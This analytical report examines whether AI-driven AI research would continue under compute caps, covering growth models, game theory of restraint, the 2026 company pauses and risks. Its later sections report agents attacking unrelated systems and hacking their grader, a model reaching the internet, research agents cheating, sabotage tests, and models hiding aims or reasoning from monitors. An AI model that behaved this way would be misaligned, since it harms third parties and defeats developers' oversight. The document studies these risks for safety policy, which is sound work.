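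But effort would not freeze completely, because better models do more research on the same chips. Whether this is enough to offset the growing difficulty is the central question about recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if growth speeds up with no increase in staff, compute or other outside inputs. It occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

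return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The return to research is 1, and the researchers put the response of capability to software efficiency at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least about 1/6.5, or 15%. They estimate the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when AI brought engineers little measurable benefit, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. By then, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. That is below the 15% needed, and the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so on these numbers the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

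That conclusion is uncertain because the return to research depends on the rate of software progress, and the estimates of that rate in the first table vary widely. If software improves sixfold each year and the other values stay the same, the required gain drops to about 9% a point, which roughly equals the estimated gain. With tenfold progress it drops to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. However, research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the required gain again. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

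The average since early 2025 also hides any recent change. In Anthropic's informal staff polls, the estimated gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the two models are less than about 4.5 index points apart, the estimate rose by more than 15% per point. The polls are weak evidence, so this calculation mainly shows how close plausible numbers can come to the threshold.

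Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In a September 2026 essay, he argues that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while the numbers from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. His evidence on present systems comes mostly from OpenAI's own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. The length of task they could do with 80% reliability was about 15 minutes in July, the same as the average for the year so far. A model would need to be far more reliable to lead weeks of research. Still, research that people and models do together can become much faster even if models can't work alone for long, and a slowdown has to deal with that kind of research first.

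More agents may not help as much as the formula for AI labour suggests either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running agents in parallel solves many problems faster but brings steeply diminishing returns on harder ones. A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports him in one setting, speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people could still buy further improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% of speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and researchers building newer models will have better agents.

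In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly argues that self-improvement is real and that a year or more of rapid progress is likely, but that a fast takeoff does not follow. In the terms used by Cunningham and colleagues, this is a loop whose product is below 1, so each round of improvement contributes less to the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the time for one turn of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

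A temporary speed-up in software progress could undermine a compute cap even if the loop never sustains itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes the initial speed-up, if AI could do all of the research, to be between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. At 8 times the pace, the 243-fold erosion of the cap that would otherwise take five years would take about seven and a half months. Progress could then slow, as it does in the model when software approaches its limits, but the cap would already have lost most of its effect. Forecasts of when a bottleneck would slow progress are unreliable. Infobae notes that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks at Anthropic changed several times during its eleven weeks there.

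### The effect of a tenfold cut in research compute

A regulator could cut research compute rather than only freeze it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model of AI development that a company's progress would become about 6 times slower if it lost 90% of its research compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The estimate assumes that the cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs.

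Let E be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model so far. It grows each year by T × S, where T is the compute spent on training that year and S is software efficiency. The pace of progress is the proportional growth of E:

pace = TS / E

If the company's compute falls by a factor of k, T falls to T/k and the pace at first falls by the same factor, so k = 10 cuts it to a tenth. The pace then partly recovers, because E does not shrink (the company keeps its existing model) and S keeps improving, which makes each remaining operation more productive. The pace rises until it equals the growth rate of S.

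Software efficiency S follows the same law of diminishing returns as before, with growth rate R / S^β. Research effort R is proportional to compute raised to a power ζ, so cutting compute by a factor of k reduces R by a factor of k^ζ. ζ is below 1 because losing 90% of the compute removes less than 90% of the useful research.

Now compare the company with one that has frozen its compute without cutting it, at the moment each reaches the same capability E. In both, the pace of progress equals the growth rate of software:

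TS / E = R / S^β, which gives S^(1+β) = ER / T

The cut divides R by k^ζ and T by k, so it multiplies the right-hand side by k^(1−ζ). To reach the same capability, the company with less compute therefore needs software that is better by a factor of k^((1−ζ)/(1+β)). It has to make up in methods what it lacks in chips, and has used up more of the easy ideas by the time it gets there. The total slowdown N combines the direct loss of research effort with this extra difficulty:

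N = k^ζ × k^(β(1−ζ)/(1+β)) = k^((ζ+β)/(1+β))

ζ is about 0.4 in the model, because AI researchers guessed in interviews and surveys that ten times the experiment compute would give about 2.5 times the research effort. With k = 10 and β = 1, the company needs software about twice as good at each level of capability, so the slowdown is 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0. With β = 2, the slowdown is 6.3. If ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), only the direct loss would remain, and the slowdown would be 2.5. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, software could not compensate at all, and the slowdown would approach the full factor of 10.

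The roughly sixfold slowdown is relative to a company whose compute and human labour have stopped growing, so the reduction from today's pace would be larger. How much a freeze alone achieves depends on when it begins. In one run of the model, AI fully automates software engineering (the Automated Coder milestone) in 2030 if compute keeps growing. Stopping growth in experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, while stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because the most important chips and software are already in place. The later freeze still lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about 4 years.

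The estimate's range comes mostly from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress, which determines how large β must be. The value of ζ comes from people's guesses about a situation they have never been in, and the derivation assumes it stays constant over a tenfold change. A company that could move its remaining compute to the most productive uses would slow down less than one that cuts everything equally. But the model treats development as one continuous training run in which old work is never lost. If an important new method required training from scratch, a company with a tenth of the compute would take far longer to catch up with its own earlier model.

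The estimate also depends on how a model counts compute from past training. Some models multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by today's software efficiency. In such a model, a better method immediately improves training that finished years ago, and a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by only about half or less. In reality, a company has to use new compute to benefit from a new method.

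### Time horizons and the missing AI researchers

In their study of compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress depends much more strongly on compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate.

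Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and software progress depends on experiment compute, with ideas getting harder to find. If experiment compute grows at a constant rate, software progress settles at a rate proportional to it. Both parts of the gain then come from compute, which leads to

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where c is a constant. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. If compute stops growing, progress eventually stops. Using OpenAI's own projection of its spending, which slows after about 2028, the researchers find that AI would reach tasks of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

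As a check, the paper compares AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used nearly the same training methods across sizes. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the paper's model requires over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top of that range. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it cannot test the claim that software progress depends only on experiment compute, which the strong result depends on.

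The equation also implies that a one-time cut in compute slows progress only temporarily, and that a longer slowdown requires limiting compute growth as well. Suppose a regulator cut a company's research compute tenfold and then let it grow at its previous rate. If that rate were 3.3 times a year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues cite for growth in the world's AI chips, the company would regain its former level of compute after about two years and then progress as fast as before.

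Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which human researchers matter. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so a complete freeze would remove about 90% of that growth and continued hiring would supply the rest. Neither version includes AI researchers whose numbers can grow on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their equations rule out a runaway loop in software and would stop being accurate if one began. The AI Futures Model includes AI labour, but more coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold. Including AI labour is the main reason progress continues after a freeze in that model and dies out in the one by Whitfill and colleagues.

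METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a partial test. METR is confident that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so if compute alone explained it, experiment compute would need to have grown faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. He models progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the labour, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast with research compute fixed, and twice as fast if research compute also doubles. Allowing for growth in research compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. After METR's report appeared, some sceptical employees of rival companies observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed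 to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee.

Tadepalli argues from an incentive, and Anthropic keeps confidential the kind of figures that would confirm his argument. If he is right, a limit on research compute would remove much of the recent acceleration, while a cap on final training runs would not reduce the extra experiments. If METR's figure of 80% is closer to the truth, a limit on research compute would still slow Anthropic, but its agents would make up for more of the loss.

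## Why developers would keep improving AI with AI during a slowdown

All these estimates assume that a company under a limit keeps looking for better methods. It has several reasons to, and a cap on training runs strengthens some of them.

### What better methods are worth under a cap

A company that wants ten times the effective compute can normally buy more chips or improve its methods. If a regulator caps training runs, it can only improve its methods. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the compute. But companies were already working on efficient methods when they could buy all the chips they wanted, because those methods saved money. A cap probably changes which methods they look for more than how hard they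 look.

Efficiency is also profitable without a larger model. If a new method halves the compute needed for each answer, the company can serve twice as many customers from the same chips, or run twice as many research agents. This is probably the most reliable motive, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do or how long the limits last. Companies also need something new to sell. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Under a cap, it would use better methods to keep up that cadence.

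Unused chips still cost money, so developers have a reason to keep using them during a slowdown. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts Anthropic's agreements for compute at $475 billion over the next decade, and the company can't cancel most of them. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. However, developers could use the chips to serve customers instead of improving AI. Anthropic could also afford to leave some idle for a while, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.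 The motive to use the chips to improve AI is strongest when a cap frees more of them than customers will pay for.

Staff are easier to redeploy than chips. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic put off its next pretraining run, it was already moving people from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to security and alignment, and that it then moved more than 100 others. So a company can choose to keep its researchers busy on work other than capability.

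Research on methods is attractive to a company that intends to break the rules because it is easy to hide. A frontier training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks, while a better method may be a few pages of code that an agent tested on a small cluster. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. This is a sensible protection against theft, but it also means outsiders can see less of the research. Methods do leak when researchers change employers, but this doesn't help a regulator, because it speeds up other companies even as it reduces the first company's advantage.

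Companies also have a motive to prepare for the end of the limits. After the two-year freeze in the earlier example, a company that had stopped improving its methods would need nine times the compute to match a rival that had continued. This motive depends on the company expecting the limits to end suddenly. If the permitted size of training runs rises slowly on a published schedule, the benefits of the accumulated methods won't all arrive at once.

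Finally, a company can present AI-driven research as safety work. During its delay, Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and training environments to make its models better aligned, but developers also improve both to make models more capable. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. If a rule exempted safety research, companies would have a strong reason to relabel some of their other research as safety work.

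These motives can reinforce one another. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, which it calls "closing the loop", and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

### Conitzer's two-player game

How much a company gains by holding back depends on what its rivals do. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models this as a game between two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that goes ahead gains 1. Each start also causes an expected damage of r to both players, so r measures the damage relative to the private benefit. With r = 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

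| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| A holds back | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If both go ahead, A gains 1 and suffers damage of 3/4 twice, which leaves −1/2. If only A holds back, it gets −3/4. If B holds back, A gets 1/4 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. So A does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both end up at −1/2 although both would have preferred 0.

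Going ahead changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. If r is below 1/2, both players go ahead and both end up better off. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they face the dilemma: each gains by going ahead, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. If r is above 1, each player holds back even without an agreement, because going ahead would lower its own payoff.

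That version assumes that the damage from two starts adds up. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second start adds no damage, for example because either every such process would end humanity or none would. With r = 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one lights candles anyway, the other can't save the house by giving them up. He thinks AI companies could end up in this bad outcome through habit, since they are used to everyone pushing ahead.

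In this second game, the outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is −r(1 − p) from holding back and 1 − r from going ahead. Holding back is better when p is above 1/r. At r = 3/2, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back, while at r = 3, just over one-third is enough.

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second start adds half as much damage as the first. Going ahead then changes a player's payoff by 1 − r if the rival holds back and by 1 − r/2 if the rival goes ahead. This gives four ranges:

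| Damage r | What each player does | What would make restraint stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Goes ahead, and both prefer this to mutual restraint | A penalty imposed from outside |
| 2/3 to 1 | Goes ahead, though both would prefer mutual restraint | A penalty, or a credible threat to retaliate |
| 1 to 2 | Copies the other | Proof that the other is holding back |
| Above 2 | Holds back | Nothing further |

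The game leaves out damage to everyone else. Two companies in the first range could both profit while the public bears most of the risk, and they would then have no reason to restrain each other.

### Penalties, verification and beliefs about danger

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 3/4, a penalty works if its expected size exceeds what a player gains by going ahead, which is 1/4 of the private benefit. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed half of the private benefit. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed two and a half times the benefit. The lower detection rate may be more realistic because research on methods is easy to hide, and few companies could pay a fine that large if the benefit is leadership of the industry.

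Verification alone does not solve this dilemma, because A gains by going ahead even when it knows that B is holding back. Verification helps if B can respond to what it finds. Suppose the payoffs in the first table recur every month and B resumes its own research once it discovers A's cheating. A gains 1/4 for each month its cheating stays hidden and loses 1/2 for each month after that. In a 24-month slowdown, A benefits from cheating from the start only if it can hide it for more than 16 months.

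The threat of retaliation weakens as the slowdown nears its end. If discovery takes three months, A gains by starting at any time in the last four and a half months, because B would have too little time left to retaliate. B can work this out too and has a reason to start slightly earlier, so a fixed end date can undermine an agreement well before that date. A slowdown that ends when the companies meet certain conditions avoids part of this problem.

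The players' beliefs about r matter as much as the rules. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI could kill humans within a decade at over 10%. But his chief executive, Amodei, argues that the risk depends on developers' choices and that the right ones can make it very small. A company that holds this view may think its own research is much safer than its rivals'. In the version where damage adds up, a company's decision depends only on the damage it expects from its own research, so it could believe its rival's research will lead to catastrophe and still go ahead with its own.

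The private benefit may also grow. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all of the research, the same pause might leave the company several months behind. Because r is measured relative to the benefit, a larger benefit lowers r, and two companies that would have held back could end up in the dilemma.

Conitzer acknowledges that it is a simplification to treat starting recursive self-improvement as a single decision, and he suggests that a clear red line could make it one. Without such a line, a company makes thousands of small decisions about faster code and better data. Each looks nearly harmless on its own, so a company that would refuse to start full recursive self-improvement could still approve them all.

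### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies have written this reasoning into their policies. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It now promises such restraint only while it thinks it has a "significant lead" over its rivals, a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* attributes to Axios. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to 80,000 Hours.

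Anthropic's condition limits how long a pause can last. The company holds back while it is well ahead, but pausing lets its rivals catch up. If it led by three months and its closest rival kept working at full speed, it could pause for less than three months before the pledge lapsed. A company without a significant lead has no obligation to pause.

Anthropic's June offer comes closer to solving the Stag Hunt, because the company would stop if others did. Fortune (2026) quotes the condition as "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, since at least one rival will always refuse. That may be too cynical. A conditional promise is easy to make, but a regulator can also learn from it which assurances the company wants, and governments could supply some of them.

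### What companies stopped in 2026, and what they continued

Both companies voluntarily slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training of the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, work on products |
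| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Less risky RL environments, product releases |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal inference of frontier models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape; services for customers |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, product releases |

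OpenAI's August pause followed the July attack in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it used the two-week pause to strengthen its network controls, monitoring and alignment training. Fortune (2026) reported that other research continued. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's own August measures. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had built a system that blocks models' attempts to escape a test.

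OpenAI's September pause went furthest because it affected internal inference, which AI research agents depend on. It began after a model in training had gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed after 11 days, having patched flaws that its agents found during the tests. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself judged the new protections sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, narrower pause, in which the company stopped internal access to one model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

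Anthropic's pretraining delay did not follow an incident. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely ahead of one another by more than a few months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something, since a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk.

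Even if the six-week delay is exactly as Anthropic describes, it may hardly affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. He adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay.

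Amodei sounds less pessimistic. According to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale work would recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it. Both claims could be true. Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late, and the company could lose part of its lead, while the methods that determine later progress keep improving almost on schedule.

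### Reputation, accidents and staff

Wang and Soni cite analysts and experts who say no leading AI company would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage. The pauses of 2026 count against the strongest version of this claim. Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

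Amodei argues that reputation can spread such restraint. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the effect but suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in. He also objects that a company that races to the front to set an example gives others a reason to race.

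Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. WPXI reports that its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But the stock was joining major indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors might also react differently to a pause that stopped research or kept a product off the market.

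There is clearer evidence that fear of accidents slows companies down, since OpenAI's summer and autumn training pauses both followed security failures. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also means that a company's own caution protects it only partly. Fear of accidents also doesn't always stop a company from taking risks itself. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

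Staff can see research that customers, investors and journalists cannot, so they could object to work on methods as well as to risky releases. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the July letter on pacing, and companies compete hard for such people. Staff have less influence when the most worried among them leave. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning reached a wide audience, but he could no longer see what either company's agents were working on.

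## What could go wrong if self-improvement continues

A company that keeps using AI to improve AI during a slowdown will not necessarily harm anyone, since most of the changes are ordinary ones, such as faster code or cleaner data. Harm requires several things to go wrong in sequence, and the evidence is much stronger for some of those steps than for others.

### Nobody understands the new systems

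AI agents could propose and test changes faster than people can study them, and a company could adopt the changes anyway because test scores go up. After several generations, nobody would be able to explain why the models behave as they do, and a dangerous fault could stay hidden until a very capable model is already in use.

Anthropic's trouble with reviewing all of Claude's code is evidence for the first link in this chain. Conitzer thinks people may keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple tool in a familiar setting, few people are likely to overrule a superhuman AI about its even more capable successor.

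Developers can still monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. That reasoning is reportedly harder to follow in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models. If so, reviewers are losing a source of evidence just as they have more to review. AI-driven research may not have caused the decline, because human researchers can also choose training methods that make reasoning harder to read. Less readable reasoning also doesn't prove that a model is hiding something.

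A compute cap could also make AI reasoning harder to monitor. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a developer with plenty of compute can run huge models that reason in legible text, while one that has to rely on better software may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal states that people can't read.

AI can also help people study AI, so the weakest assumption in this argument is that their understanding can't speed up too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in alignment, which means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the later training of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model scored nearly as well on an alignment test as Anthropic's own version. However, Sonnet 5 had a benchmark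 to work against. No benchmark exists for failures that haven't been described yet, and some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make them slow to study.

The AI's safety research could also be wrong in ways nobody notices. If the research finds no way to make the next model safe, the company at least knows that it has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the worse case, in which the results look convincing but contain errors that both people and AI agents miss, so the company goes ahead with false confidence. This could happen even if every model is trying to help, because much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check.

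### Sabotage and inherited aims

If a misaligned model did AI research, it could skew safety experiments or choose training data that gives the next model the same aims. To succeed, it would need lasting aims, the ability to hide them during tests, enough freedom to act on them and a way to get its changes past review.

According to Amodei, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The incident is evidence that many agents can cooperate to pursue a goal by means their developers never authorised. This matters for AI research because research agents also work towards scores, such as how fast a small model trains.

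But the agents at Hugging Face were taking a security test, not training a successor. An agent that pursues a good grade today may have no aim for the next model. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast is about cyberattacks and gives little indication of what research agents would do.

Research agents sometimes cheat. In the experiments with automated alignment researchers, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (about 2.4%), and none of the confirmed attempts ended up among the methods the agents reported. This is mildly reassuring, but the monitor examined runs only after the fact and may have missed some cheating.

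Current models don't appear to sabotage research of their own accord, and they can't do all research tasks alone, so *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) used a human expert to play the misaligned researcher. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models directly for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a model acts as a research assistant inside a frontier company and has to improve, change or monitor an AI model. In some scenarios that model is the assistant itself, so an assistant with a tendency to protect itself would have a reason to interfere.

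The least supported step is from cheating for a score to holding a long-term aim that a model would protect across generations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a clean record offers limited comfort, because a misaligned model that understands its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needs to. An honest model would have the same clean record, so this argument doesn't show how likely the danger is. But it gives regulators a reason not to rely on the good behaviour of weak models when judging much stronger ones. One advantage of keeping the newest models out of research for a while, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is that it delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

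### One developer pulls ahead unseen

A developer whose models do exactly what it wants could still cause harm. Suppose its research speeds up more than its rivals' does, and it keeps its newest models inside the company. Outsiders judge its progress by the models it sells. By the time they notice how far ahead it is, the company could have enough of an advantage to overpower its competitors or even governments. Kokotajlo fears that one company could go from the brink of runaway progress to superintelligence in about a month without anyone else knowing.

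METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on three models that the public had not seen. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that companies could still learn from training if a slowdown restricted only releases. Such a slowdown would therefore widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders see.

There is less reason to think the lead would grow very large. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their methods leak. If the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself, a three-month lead will probably stay a matter of months.

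The gap could grow if one developer broke a slowdown while the others obeyed it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from an older estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings, or just over two years, to catch up, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. At the highest estimate of software progress given earlier, a factor of 10 a year, those times fall to one year and two years. Carlsmith notes that the rate could rise or fall during a pause.

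Kokotajlo thinks people who worry about small secret projects often miss an implication of their own view. If a hidden project with few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the main companies could do so within months if nothing held them back. So the faster a secret project could progress, the more dangerous it would be to have no slowdown.

### When the limits stop binding

A slowdown can also fail after working for years. If the limits end or someone evades them, the compute, methods and data that accumulated in the meantime could make capability jump before safety measures and laws have caught up. AI Impacts suggests measuring this overhang by how many factors of ten a leading company could quickly add to its training compute if the rules allowed, but that measure leaves out methods and data.

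| What accumulates | How it builds up | How soon it could raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories keep producing them while training runs stay small | As soon as the developer moves them from other work to training |
| Methods | People and agents keep testing ideas on small models, or a regulator bans methods that developers already know | Almost at once if they work at any scale; later if they need large trial runs |
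| Data | Companies generate training data early and store it | When the next large run starts |

Even a very strict rule leaves some of these sources open. The AI Futures Project considers a pause in which companies must spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies might still generate data ahead of time, and their human staff could keep making inference more efficient.

Lifting the limits produces a jump in capability only if it happens suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without the limits. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit could end suddenly: the law could expire, a condition for ending it could be met, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough. It is less clear whether developers could then catch up. The possibilities for a company that stops for two years range from immediately reaching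 the capability it would have had without the pause to resuming at its old pace and staying two years behind.

AI Impacts expects AI capabilities to jump when a pause ends, but to recover only part of the lost progress. A developer can carry out a training run of 10²⁸ operations better if it did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and user data, so a pause deprives the developer of resources for further progress. However, AI agents can keep improving methods during the pause, which probably makes the jump larger than if only people did research.

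There is no jump if the limits last and nobody can evade them, or if the limits rise gradually. A policy that slows the spread of ideas or makes compute more expensive doesn't create an overhang in the same way, because developers have less to accumulate.

The danger is greatest when a slowdown lets the stock of chips grow for years. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Software progress largely stops at first, but compute keeps growing. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase in compute makes runaway progress about five times as fast, progress after a breakdown of the deal would be about 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600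 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These figures are very sensitive to the factor of five. The AI Futures Project estimated that losing nine-tenths of a company's research compute would slow its research by a factor of 3.5 to 8. If the same range applied to gains, the speed-up in 2033 would be between 12-fold and 64-fold, and the year would shrink to between a month and six days. Forethought adds that the extra chips could make runaway progress possible if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented it.

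### Ending a slowdown without a jump

AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for what follows a ceiling on training compute, and suggests raising the ceiling gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. The schedule has to account for software progress. After the two-year freeze in the earlier example, training runs of the pre-freeze size would have nine times as much effective compute as before. If the regulator at first permits runs only a third that size, the first new models gain only a factor of three, and continuing software progress multiplies effective compute by about three each year even if the limit stays the same.

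A regulator could release methods gradually too, by approving a few at a time and studying a model that uses them before approving more. Carlsmith argues for step-by-step approval in general. He prefers an arrangement in which developers have to meet safety standards at every new level of capability and have a realistic way of meeting them. He thinks it is misleading to picture a slowdown as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged if "the dam breaks".

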